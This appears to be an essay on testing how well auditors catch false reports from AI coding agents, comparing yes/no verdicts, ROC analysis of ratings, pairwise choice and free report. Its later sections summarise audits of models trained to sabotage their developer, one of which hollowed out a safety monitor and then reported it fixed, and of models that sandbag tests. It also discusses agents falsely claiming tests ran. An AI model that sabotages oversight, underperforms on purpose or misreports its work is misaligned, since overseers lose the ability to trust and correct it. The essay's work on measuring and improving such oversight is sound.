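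The US Air Force ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases to find out how well its technicians could detect cracks. It tested 121 technicians with ultrasound and 133 with eddy-current displays, and each technician only said whether a crack was present. Swets and colleagues plotted the results, and the points covered almost the entire usable area of the graph, with false-alarm rates from 0 to nearly 100%. The technicians had no common cutoff for reporting a crack. If one technician found more cracks than another but also raised more false alarms, he might have been better at detecting cracks or just had a laxer cutoff.

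Computing d′ doesn't solve the problem, because it replaces the missing data with an assumption that the two underlying distributions are equally wide. In *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* (1986), Swets graded common measures of accuracy by how well the ROC curves they imply match real ones. He gave percentage correct a "D" and d′ a "C", because real data don't support that assumption.

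The same yes/no answers can produce different AUC rankings, depending on how widely the evidence is assumed to spread. Auditors A (69% hits and 31% false alarms) and C (31% and 7%) tie at an AUC of 0.76 if evidence from false and honest reports is spread equally widely. If evidence from false reports is spread 1.5 times as widely as evidence from honest ones, A's AUC is still about 0.76, but C's is 0.66.

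Supporters of yes/no tests can answer that an employer can sometimes choose between A and C without knowing who has the better curve. If 5% of reports are false, then in every 1,000 reports A would catch about 19 more false ones than C and wrongly flag about 230 more honest ones. A is the better choice if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, and C is better if it is less than that. This comparison requires no assumption about the shape of the curves.

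However, this assumes that A and C will keep their present cutoffs. If the employer plans to change the instructions or the penalties, the testers need to know how each auditor would perform at other cutoffs. They can either collect ratings or repeat the test with strict and lax instructions, which takes more trials. The objection therefore refutes claims about which auditors are more able, but not claims about how much protection they provide as they currently work.

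### What to report with a verdict

A hit rate is impossible to interpret without the false-alarm rate of the same auditors under the same instructions. An auditor who catches 15% of false reports may have a d′ of 1 and a strict cutoff, or may be flagging 15% of all reports at random. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate but no limit on false alarms, and manufacturers complied. The Federal Aviation Administration once ordered collision-warning devices on airliners shut down because they distracted pilots and air traffic controllers so badly.

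Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many honest reports. An auditor who wrongly flags none of 50 honest reports could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 with no false alarms. Testers should therefore publish the numbers of targets and non-targets along with the percentages.

They should also give each auditor's hit and false-alarm rates, because averaging the rates across auditors can understate their ability. Suppose two auditors both have a d′ of 1, but one is strict (31% hits and 7% false alarms) and the other is lax (93% and 69%). Their average rates are 62% and 38%, which give a d′ of only 0.62. The Air Force technicians differed at least this much in their cutoffs.

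Since the cutoff depends on circumstances, readers need to know how many of the reports were false, what the auditors knew about that number, and what happened when they flagged a report. If a flag has no consequences in the test but would delay a product release at work, auditors may use a different cutoff at work. This seriously limits the claim that yes/no tests measure real protection.

Finally, testers should ask for the reason behind each flag. Chen and colleagues found that when models rejected a bad recommendation, they named the requirement it violated in 98.1% of cases. Without such a check, an auditor who rejects a false test report because of a badly named variable would be credited with catching the false report.

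## The case for rating scales

Ratings let testers see how an auditor would do at several cutoffs instead of one. If auditors grade each report from 1 to 6, testers can work out afterwards what would have happened if the auditors had flagged only the 6s, or the 5s and 6s, or any wider range. Testers don't need to guess which cutoff an overseer will later use, or repeat the test when the penalties change. *Ready to ROC?*, a tutorial on ROC analysis, treats such confidence ratings as best practice in memory research.

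### Building the curve

Suppose Auditor A rates 100 false reports and 100 honest ones on the six-point scale, where 6 is the most suspicious. In each row, the last three columns show the results if A flags every report with that row's rating or higher.

| Rating | False reports | Honest reports | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 2 | 30% | 2% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 19 | 8 | 49% | 10% | 1.3 |
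| 4 | 20 | 21 | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 11 | 19 | 80% | 50% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 92% | 80% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 100% | 100% | – |

The strictest cutoff gives the first point on the ROC curve, with 30% hits and 2% false alarms. Adding the 5s gives 30% + 19% = 49% hits and 2% + 8% = 10% false alarms, and each lower rating adds another point in the same way. The cutoff at 4 reproduces A's yes/no result of 69% hits and 31% false alarms. *Effect of frontal lobe lesions on the recollection and familiarity components* builds its curves from six-point memory ratings by this procedure.

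The testers find the AUC by joining the points with straight lines and adding up the areas of the strips underneath. Each strip's width is the increase in the false-alarm rate, and its height is the average of the hit rates at its two edges. Between the cutoffs at 5 and 4, for example, the area is 0.21 × (0.49 + 0.69)/2, or 0.124. The six areas are 0.003, 0.032, 0.124, 0.142, 0.258 and 0.192, which add up to 0.75. By the area theorem, A's expected accuracy in pairs is also 0.75 if ties count as half.

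The employer can now choose a cutoff based on how bad each kind of error is, without running another test. If 5% of reports are false and a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, A should flag only the 6s. Counting each false alarm as one point, the errors on 1,000 reports then total about 159 points, compared with 200 for approving everything unread. If a miss is 19 times as bad, A should flag the 5s as well.

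The curve is least reliable at the strict end, the part that matters most when false reports are rare. A's 2% false-alarm rate comes from two honest reports that were wrongly flagged, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The scale also can't measure performance at a cutoff stricter than 6.

A supporter of yes/no tests would add that the curve shows which cutoffs A could use, but not which one A would use when a flag has consequences. Testers can ask for both a rating and a decision. In LUNA25's *Reader Study*, for example, radiologists give each lung nodule a cancer risk score from 0 to 100 and recommend how to manage it.

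### Why real curves are often lopsided

A's yes/no result gave a d′ of 1. If the two bell curves are equally wide, this implies that A would catch 15% of false reports at a 2% false-alarm rate, but the ratings show that A would catch 30%. With a lax cutoff, where A flags everything rated 2 or higher, the same d′ overestimates A's performance. It predicts that 3% of false reports get through, but 8% would. In the table, d′ falls from 1.5 to 0.6 as the cutoff moves from strict to lax, although the same auditor rated the same reports.

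This happens because A's evidence varies more for false reports than for honest ones. Even a strict cutoff catches the false reports that look worst, but some look so good that a lax cutoff misses them. The resulting ROC curve is lopsided, rising steeply at first and then flattening out.

Testers can measure the difference in width by converting the hit and false-alarm rates to z-scores and plotting the hit scores against the false-alarm scores. If both distributions are bell curves, the points form a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation of the evidence from honest reports divided by that of the evidence from false ones, so a slope of 1 means equal widths. From A's strictest cutoff to the laxest, the false-alarm z-score rises by 2.90 and the hit z-score by 1.93. The slope is therefore 0.67, and the evidence from false reports is spread about 1.5 times as widely as the evidence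 from honest ones.

Slopes below 1 are common. In *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception*, the median slope in a detection experiment was 0.86. *Greater target or lure variability?* (Chen, Heathcote and colleagues, 2023) reports that recognition memory researchers almost always find that evidence varies more for items people have seen than for new ones, but it notes exceptions. *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance* found average slopes of 0.87 and 1.11 for the same 35 people on two kinds of trial, so testers can't fix d′ with a standard correction. People also differ. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* plots the curves of one listener who fits the equal-width assumption and another who clearly doesn't.

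In memory research, one possible cause is that people learn some items better than others. Spanton and Berry (2020) tested this explanation in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*. A mix of crude and careful false reports could have a similar effect. If half the false reports were crude, with a d′ of 2.4 for Auditor A, and half were careful, with a d′ of 0.1, A's hit rates would all be within three percentage points of those in the table. A would then be good at catching crude reports and close to guessing on careful ones, but an AUC of 0.75 doesn't show that difference.

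The slope alone can't prove that such a mixture exists. *Does variability in recognition memory scale with mean memory strength* points out that several models can produce the extra variation. Testers who plant both crude and careful reports can check for a mixture directly by drawing a separate curve for each kind.

### Calibration

An employer may also want to know how much to trust a particular rating. Auditors who express their suspicion as a percentage are calibrated if 80% of the reports they rate 80% likely to be false are false, and the same holds for every other percentage.

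The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. If a calibrated auditor halved every rating, the AUC would stay the same, but 80% of the reports rated at 40% would be false. An auditor who knows that 5% of reports are false and answers "5%" every time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

Calibration also depends on prevalence. In A's test, where half of the reports were false, 94% of those rated 6 were false (30 out of 32). If A rates reports the same way at work and only 5% of them are false, 1,000 reports will include about 15 false and 19 honest ones rated 6, so only 44% of the reports rated 6 will be false. For reports rated 5, the share will drop from 70% to 11%. An auditor who learned during the test to treat a 6 as near certainty will be badly overconfident at work, even though the AUC is unchanged.

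Calibrated percentages are useful because the employer can compare them directly with the threshold set by how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. At 5% prevalence, a 6 from A implies a probability of misbehavior above that threshold, but a 5 doesn't.

AI judges, which are language models that evaluate text, can also give good scores without ordering items equally well. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1's scores for research proposals were almost as close to a human panel's scores as an individual reviewer's were, but it fell further short of the reviewer in matching the panel's ranking.

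### Ratings in a lie-detection study

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, used ratings to study how people judge human lies, rather than AI misbehavior, with an AI's help. Each of the 373 participants rated ten written accounts of events such as surgery, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. Half of the accounts were true, and half had lies embedded in them.

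Participants answered on a slider from −50 (a lie) to +50 (truthful). Above it, a second slider with the same scale showed a lie-detection AI's prediction. The AI was fictitious. The researchers generated its predictions to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and told participants which accuracy to expect.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of the AI alone | AUC of people who saw its predictions |
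|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People given the accurate AI did much worse than if they had copied its answers. People given the poor AI did slightly better than if they had copied its answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Since no group worked without an AI, the study can't show how much of the 0.76 came from the participants' own judgment. Probably little of it did, because laypeople did no better than chance at detecting lies in earlier meta-analyses cited by Loconte and colleagues.

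The ratings also show the direction in which people departed from the AI. Participants rated accounts the AI called lies an average of 19 points closer to "truthful" than the AI did, but rated accounts it called truthful only 5 points further from "truthful". The AUC fell because participants also changed the order of the accounts, rating some lies as more truthful than some true accounts. Shifting every rating toward "truthful" by the same amount would not have changed the AUC.

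Loconte and colleagues conclude that people resist confident accusations in particular. Part of that pattern could come from the scale. A participant who ignored the AI and left the slider at 0 would be about 5 points from an unsure prediction and 45 points from a very confident one. The scale doesn't explain why people moved further from accusations than from predictions of truthfulness. That difference looks like a real reluctance to accuse.

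### People use scales differently

The AUCs in the lie-detection study combine ratings from many people, and pooling ratings can understate ability just as averaging yes/no rates can. If two auditors each have an AUC of 0.76, but one finds every report two standard deviations more suspicious than the other does, their pooled AUC is about 0.69, because the more suspicious auditor rates many honest reports higher than the other rates false ones.

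The usual remedy is to standardize each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Song, Riley and colleagues did this with translators' error scores in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025). In the example, standardizing would bring the AUC back to 0.76. But it assumes that both auditors saw a similar mix of reports. If one received more false reports, standardizing would remove a real difference. Standardized percentages also no longer express probabilities, so testers need to check calibration first.

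Standardizing doesn't help when a single person uses the scale inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets in which people had scored chatbot replies or the harmfulness of requests. One person gave the same exchange, "Hello" and a standard greeting in return, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 out of 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0.

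Ghafouri and colleagues had people rate the harm of pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. The two scores were within 15 points of each other for 71% of the pairs and more than 30 points apart for 17%. Less consistent raters also tended to see less harm, and removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The researchers leave open whether removing them would lead to better-trained models.

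Anchored scales, which define what each rating means, only partly solve the problem of inconsistent ratings. In the running example, a 6 could mean that something in the report would be impossible if the tests had run. Song and colleagues studied professional translators who had detailed definitions of error types and severity. Even so, when the translators judged two translations of a text separately, they marked an error that appeared in both the same way only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. Judging the translations side by side raised these rates to 68% and 79%.

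Choices between pairs are also unstable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and the participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that they weren't strongly committed to their original choices, though it doesn't show that those choices were arbitrary.

### Averages can hide severe failures

Suppose an auditor rates 100 reports from one coding agent and gives 98 of them a 1 and two of them a 6. Another agent's 100 reports get 90 ratings of 1 and 10 ratings of 2. Both agents average 1.1, although the first almost certainly invented two test results and the second was at worst a little vague. Averaging over auditors can also hide a false claim. If one of three auditors spots the claim and gives the report a 6 while the others give it a 1, the average is 2.7, which is on the honest half of the scale.

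The ROC curve avoids this problem because it uses the individual ratings. Evaluations that summarize a system by its average score do have the problem, but they can fix it by reporting how many outputs exceeded a given rating. Severity categories also help. Song and colleagues' translators marked each error as major if it significantly changed the meaning and minor otherwise, so the number of serious errors remained visible beside the overall score.

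An overall quality rating can also hide a failure within a single output, if good writing outweighs a false claim. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in AI judges that chose between two answers. It examined 100 wrong choices in which the judge had first listed each answer's strengths and weaknesses. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer but preferred it anyway. Asking auditors to rate the specific suspicion that the tests never ran, instead of the report's overall quality, reduces this risk.

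### Ratings and pairwise choices often disagree

If both formats measured the same judgment without error, the output with the better rating would also win a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) checked this with 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. One group of 13 people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose between the two answers or called them equal. The two formats gave different results for about 59% of the pairs.

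| | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favored the same answer | 27% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13% |
| Only one format gave a tie | 45% |
| The formats favored opposite answers | 14% |

Most of the disagreement between the formats comes from cases where one produced a tie and the other did not. But when both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

Part of the disagreement between formats is ordinary disagreement between people, since each group used only one format. The two formats agreed 63% of the time, counting a tie on only one side as half an agreement. Under the same scoring, one person's pairwise choice matched the majority of three others also 63% of the time. Changing the format therefore made about as much difference as changing the person. But the format probably had some effect of its own, because the comparison between formats combined three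 people's answers on each side and so should have shown somewhat more agreement.

The format can also change which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues built two improved versions of the chatbot, one using ratings and the other using pairwise choices. When people compared answers directly with those of a reference model, the pairwise version gained 11 percentage points over the original chatbot and the ratings version gained 5. When people rated the answers, the pairwise version gained 4 points and the ratings version gained 5. The format matters for training as well as testing, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training on rankings as the common practice.

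Song and colleagues' study is a better test, because the same three translators judged each translation in every format. Marking errors in one translation at a time and choosing the better of two gave the same result for only about 55% of pairs. Yet the formats ranked the translation systems almost identically, with one reversal in ten comparisons. Some of the disagreement could be due to timing, since the translators judged single translations in 2023 and side-by-side pairs in 2024.

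Averaging over many judgments evidently cancels much of the disagreement. In one dataset in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores correlated at 0.85 with a scale derived from people's pairwise choices. This supports using ratings to rank ten systems, but it gives much less support to an overseer who has to decide about one report.

Studies of AI judges suggest that ratings miss differences between responses largely because the scales are coarse. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), AI judges assessed 403 pairs of responses for how appropriately they used a person's history. When the judges scored each response from 1 to 5, the better response scored higher in 63% of pairs, tied in 36%, and scored lower in about 1%. When they compared the two responses directly, they chose the better one in 89% of pairs. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic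 LLM Alignment* (2026) also found that scores from 0 to 10 missed subtle changes that pairwise comparison picked up. A finer scale could reduce ties if auditors can use the extra levels consistently.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that direct comparison makes AI judges give too much weight to unimportant differences in tone and style. This weakness matters for misbehavior that is designed to look good. Jeong and colleagues tested AI judges on ordinary answers and on polished answers that failed to follow the instructions. On ordinary answers, GPT-4o agreed with people 69% of the time when comparing answers and 52% when scoring them one at a time. On the polished answers, scoring one at a time did better, by 88% to 86% for GPT-4o and by 52% to 36% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

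Ties may explain part of that reversal. The judges gave whole-number scores to the ordinary answers but finer scores, which rarely tie, to the polished ones. The gap on polished answers was also much smaller for the stronger model, so these results are only weak evidence that human auditors would do better with single ratings.

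## The case for free report

In rating, verdict and forced-choice tasks, people answer a question someone else wrote, but in real oversight they usually start without one. A coding agent may give a developer several changed files and a report that falsely says the tests were run, with no hint that this line deserves more attention than any other. To catch the false claim, the developer has to read that line closely, consider that the tests may never have run, become suspicious enough to say so, and describe the problem well enough for someone to check it.

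Supporters of free report argue that a test of oversight should require the auditor to find the relevant line, name the fault and weigh the evidence. A tester who asks "Did the agent really run the tests?" has already done the first two for the auditor.

### What a question gives away

When asked directly about the tests, Auditor A flags 69% of false reports and 31% of honest ones. Suppose that without the question, only 40% of jobs prompt A to wonder whether the tests ran. Even if A judges those jobs just as well as before, A will catch about 28% of the false reports (0.40 × 0.69) and wrongly flag about 12% of the honest ones. The usual formulas then give a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.9, compared with 1 and 0 in the yes/no test. Lapses of attention can make an auditor look both less perceptive and more reluctant to flag reports.

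A question is especially helpful when the fault is an omission. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI tools that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, points out that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognize that something is absent. An auditor has the same difficulty when a report confidently describes a test run that never happened. The code may look fine, and nothing on the page prompts the auditor to ask for the log.

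An employer could easily give every overseer a checklist with questions such as "Did the tests run?", and a yes/no test would then fairly represent the job. But a checklist works only for faults that someone has already thought of, and red teams and auditors exist in large part to find the kinds of misbehavior that nobody put on the list.

### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

Medicine provides some evidence about open-ended review, though the faults are ordinary errors and not misbehavior. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and checked what the physicians changed before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians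 failed to deal adequately with the errors, a hit rate of 25% to 35%. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. They must have edited roughly another 30% but sent them without adequately correcting the error. If the researchers had counted every edited draft as a catch, the hit rate would have been 55% to 65%, about twice the real figure. With only four errors, the exact rates depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

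Open-ended review can also work well. *For the record* cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. Those reviewers may have had an easier task than someone overseeing a coding agent. Garbled words tend to stand out, and a clinician remembers the consultation, whereas the overseer wasn't there when the agent did the work.

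Scores in free report also depend on how long people are willing to look. Clinicians in one simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 patient-physician conversations, reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than it would take to write their own. An overseer who checks thoroughly enough to catch most errors could therefore use up the time the AI was supposed to save. A test that allows half an hour per report will overstate what the same person catches in a five-minute review.

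Calculating any of these hit rates required knowing where the errors were. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of British family doctors, 44% of those who used AI note-taking said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. A doctor who finds errors in 20% of notes could be catching 90% of the faulty notes, in which case about 22% of all notes are faulty, or only 30% of them, in which case about 67% are.

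Giving reviewers a list of error types helps them search, but it doesn't show how many errors they miss, which is why testers use seeded cases. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), physicians checked 356 AI-written notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated how much harm each error could do. The list reminds physicians to consider what might be missing, so it gives more help than free report but less than a question about one particular fault.

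### Why people keep quiet

A physician who sends a faulty draft may have noticed nothing wrong, or may have had a doubt and not raised it. Memory researchers have studied this second kind of silence by comparing forced report, in which people must answer every question, with free report, in which they may skip some. An auditor in a free-report test can also stay silent but, unlike participants in the memory studies, must work out what to ask.

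*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes how people decide whether to answer a question. A person finds the best available answer, estimates the probability that it is right, and gives it only if that probability reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

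Free report calls for two scores. Quantity is the share of all questions that the person answers correctly, and accuracy is the share of the given answers that are correct. If a witness names three of the five people who were at a crime scene and no one else, quantity is 60% and accuracy is 100%. If the witness also names someone who wasn't there, accuracy falls to 75% and quantity stays the same. For an auditor, quantity corresponds to the hit rate, and accuracy to the share of flags that are correct.

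Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, they had to answer everything and state their confidence. The second time, they could skip questions, and each right answer earned one shekel. A wrong answer cost one shekel in one group and ten in the other. The table shows the results for students who had to produce their own answers.

| Condition | Quantity | Accuracy |
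|---|---|---|
| Had to answer every question | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Could skip, wrong answers cost 1 shekel | 38.0% | 76.4% |
| Could skip, wrong answers cost 10 shekels | 38.5% | 88.1% |

Koriat and Goldsmith found that the heavier penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%. These figures include other students, who took a multiple-choice version, and are adjusted because the students who faced the heavier penalty happened to know more answers to begin with. Without the adjustment and the multiple-choice students, the heavier penalty seems to have raised accuracy without lowering quantity.

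The payoffs determine the best threshold, as they do the best cutoff in a yes/no test. The best threshold is 50% when a wrong answer costs one shekel and 91% when it costs ten. The students' estimated thresholds averaged 61% and 84% in those two cases, and 92% of their decisions fit the rule of answering whenever confidence reached the threshold.

Raising the threshold loses more correct answers the higher it already is. If a person's confidence is well calibrated and spread evenly over 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, moving the threshold from 0% to 50% raises accuracy from 50% to 75% and lowers quantity only from 50% to 41%. Moving it on to 90% raises accuracy to 95%, but quantity drops to 17%. An auditor can therefore withhold weak suspicions and lose few catches, but would lose most of them by waiting until nearly certain.

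The benefit of free report depends on people knowing which of their answers are right. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. The option to skip raised accuracy from 28% to 75% on ordinary questions, but only from 12% to 21% on deceptive ones, although the 30 students used about the same confidence threshold for answering both. The deceptive questions were also harder, so Koriat and Goldsmith compiled a set of ordinary and very difficult questions on which students did just as poorly when forced to answer. Accuracy on that set still reached 63% when students could skip.

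Misbehavior that looks honest could affect auditors in the same way. They would withhold correct suspicions as readily as mistaken ones, so they would catch less misbehavior without making their remaining flags much more reliable. The evidence is indirect, since auditors draw conclusions from documents instead of recalling facts.

The memory research also weakens the argument that free report makes people more accurate. In three experiments, Koriat and Goldsmith (1994) varied the option to skip separately from the kind of question. People who produced their own answers and people who picked from a list were almost equally accurate when both could skip. The gain in accuracy came from the option to skip, which testers could add to any format with a "can't tell" button. Free report is distinct because people must search for the misbehavior themselves.

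Koriat and Goldsmith argued that the usual signal detection methods can't properly describe the choice to withhold an answer. *No Special K!* (2007) used a variant called type-2 signal detection theory in two experiments with questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. This variant treats a person's own right answers as targets and their wrong answers as non-targets, so reporting a right answer is a hit and reporting a wrong one is a false alarm. Applied to an audit, it would measure how well auditors can tell their correct suspicions from their incorrect ones.

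### Scoring the place as well as the case

Some physicians edited a faulty draft but in the wrong place, a problem that radiologists know well. An X-ray can show several tumors or none, and a radiologist who points to a harmless shadow in the left lung has not found the tumor in the right one. If the radiologist only has to say whether the image is abnormal, answering "yes" still counts as a hit.

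Free-response scoring closes this loophole. The radiologist marks every suspicious place and rates each mark. A mark counts as a hit if it is close enough to a real abnormality, by a standard the testers set beforehand, and as a false mark otherwise. An image has no fixed number of places where a false mark could go, so the testers report the average number of false marks per image instead of a percentage.

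The same method works for coding agents. For example, an auditor could review 100 jobs, 20 of which contain a false claim about the tests, and rate every problem from 1 to 6.

| Marks counted | False claims located | Hit rate | False marks per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 6 | 5 | 25% | 0.1 |
| Rated 5 or 6 | 8 | 40% | 0.3 |
| All | 9 | 45% | 0.6 |

Plotting the hit rate against false marks per job gives a free-response ROC curve. Its horizontal axis has no upper limit, so the area under it doesn't have the simple meaning of an ordinary AUC. Researchers can avoid this by instead plotting the hit rate against the share of honest jobs that received at least one false mark, which can't exceed 100%. If this auditor's 60 false marks fell on the jobs at random, about 45% of the honest jobs would have at least one.

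Free report almost eliminates lucky guesses. An auditor who marks five lines at random in a 200-line job has a 2.5% chance of hitting the right one, compared with 50% for a guess in paired forced choice.

*Research sabotage in ML codebases* shows how different the two kinds of score can look. The study used nine machine-learning codebases, each with an honest version and one or two versions whose sabotage changed the main finding. People working with AI assistance had an AUC of 0.68 for judging whether a codebase was sabotaged. Their first proposed fix was right in 38% of cases, and one of their first five was right in 54%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best AI auditor, had an AUC of 0.77, and its first fix was right in 42% of cases.

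The auditors' 38% success rate at identifying fixes is more impressive than their AUC of 0.68, because guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 but would almost never find the right fix in a whole codebase. Even with five attempts, they failed in nearly half the cases. They often found suspicious details easily but struggled to tell whether these were deliberate or honest mistakes. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) cautions that one person wrote the sabotage for this small set of codebases, and that remembering the published papers probably raised auditors' scores.

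Omissions need their own scoring rule because they have no location to mark. If the AI never ran the tests, for example, researchers could accept a mark on the sentence claiming that the tests passed, or a general note that the log contains no test run. They have to decide which answers count before they read the notes.

### Marking errors in translations

Machine translation researchers have tried detailed error reports on a large scale. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, re-examined entries in a 2020 translation contest that had ranked systems by overall scores from 0 to 100. They asked professional translators to highlight every error, up to five per passage, and label its type and severity. The researchers usually deducted 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 25 for a hopelessly garbled passage.

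Error marking overturned the contest's rankings. For Chinese to English, a human translation rose from last of the nine entries the contest scored to second, behind another human translation. For English to German, a human translation rose from tenth place to third.

However, the study by Freitag and colleagues is stronger evidence for expert judges than for detailed reports. They also had other professional translators rate each passage from 0 to 6, and those ratings produced nearly the same ranking as the error marks. The only differences were one swapped pair of neighbors in German and a tie in Chinese. When crowd workers rated the Chinese translations on the same scale, they ranked a machine first and one of the human translations seventh.

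In the Chinese translations, the reports showed that the difference between the best human and the best machine lay almost entirely in major errors. These accounted for an average of 2.71 penalty points per passage for the human and 4.26 for the machine, while minor errors accounted for 0.74 and 0.79. Detailed marks also let users choose the weights later. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. A company worried about invented test results could apply a much larger weight to the same marks.

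Error marking remains in use, but it hasn't become fully reliable, as the inconsistent marks of Song and colleagues' translators showed.

### A blind audit of five models

Anthropic has tested open-ended search on misbehavior itself. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) examined whether the company's usual pre-release audit would expose a model trying to sabotage the company. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as saboteurs, using responses from a model instructed to sabotage Anthropic's work, with the instruction and private reasoning removed. Two were trained on responses from a model told to be subtle, and the third on responses from a model told to do as much damage as possible. One of the first two was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against the company. The researchers didn't train any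 of them to evade an audit.

The set also included two benign models. Both had extra information about Anthropic's internal work, and one was also trained on documents based on the company's constitution for Claude.

An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, scored them and wrote summaries. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. In one conversation, a user asked the model to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists, so the monitor would start again but detect nothing. The model then reported that it had fixed the problem.

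Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model. The automated agent on its own identified only one saboteur, the one trained on the most destructive examples. Its summaries of single conversations almost always flagged sabotage by the other two, but its overall report omitted it. Average scores didn't distinguish those two from the benign models either, because all five models misbehaved more than a normal Claude model. Bowman found the sabotage by opening the highest-scoring conversations, including those that scored high for bizarre behavior.

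The significance of his five correct answers depends on what he knew. If each model could have been either kind, there were 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of answers, so a guesser would have had a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. If he knew that exactly three were saboteurs, there were only 10 ways to choose them, so the chance would have been 1 in 10. His credences suggest that he didn't know. If he had, his five probabilities should have added up to 300%, and the three above 97% would have left less than 9% for the two benign models together. He put those two "below 50%" and mentioned red flags that he would have followed up in a real audit, which would be odd if his suspicion were that small. A guesser's chance was therefore probably 1 in 32.

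Even at those odds, five models are too few to establish reliable rates. By the 95% standard used earlier for false alarms, three hits out of three are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 37%, and zero false alarms out of two are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

The audit was also easier than a fully free report. Nobody told Bowman which conversations to read, but he knew he was looking for sabotage. In an earlier Anthropic exercise that came closer to the real problem, four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it.

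Misbehavior is much harder to find when a model conceals it. *Auditing games for sandbagging* describes another contest over five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two after they were allowed to train the models further. Treutlein and colleagues also expect saboteurs to be much harder to catch when their actions look like honest mistakes, because no single conversation would give them away.

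Anthropic cites the five-model audit in its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, as part of the evidence that its methods catch at least the large majority of the concerning behaviors it has studied. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agrees in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the model is very low, but doubts that the assessment is sensitive enough. METR lists milder misbehavior that the assessment missed and suspects there is more. An open-ended search can't settle such a dispute by itself, because auditors would also find nothing further if they were missing things.

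### Vague worries and false alarms

Critics can fairly object that free report requires somebody to interpret the notes. Suppose an auditor writes "I'm not entirely comfortable with the testing here" about a false report. A generous scorer would count this as catching the false claim, and a strict one wouldn't.

Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) explain why vague notes are tempting. People choose how precisely to report something as well as what to report, and they trade informativeness against accuracy. "Something is off about the testing" is more likely to be true than "the agent never ran the tests", because many different problems would make it true. If testers give full credit for vague notes, an auditor can score well by reporting vague concerns about everything.

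Testers can decide in advance how precise a note must be by asking what it would lead a reader to do. For example, a note could count if a developer who read it would check whether the tests ran. Testers can also hide from the scorers which reports were false, so that a scorer who reads accusations into vague notes will do so for honest reports too. If vague notes earn an auditor credit on 60 of 100 false reports but also count as accusations against 55 of 100 honest ones, d′ is only about 0.13.

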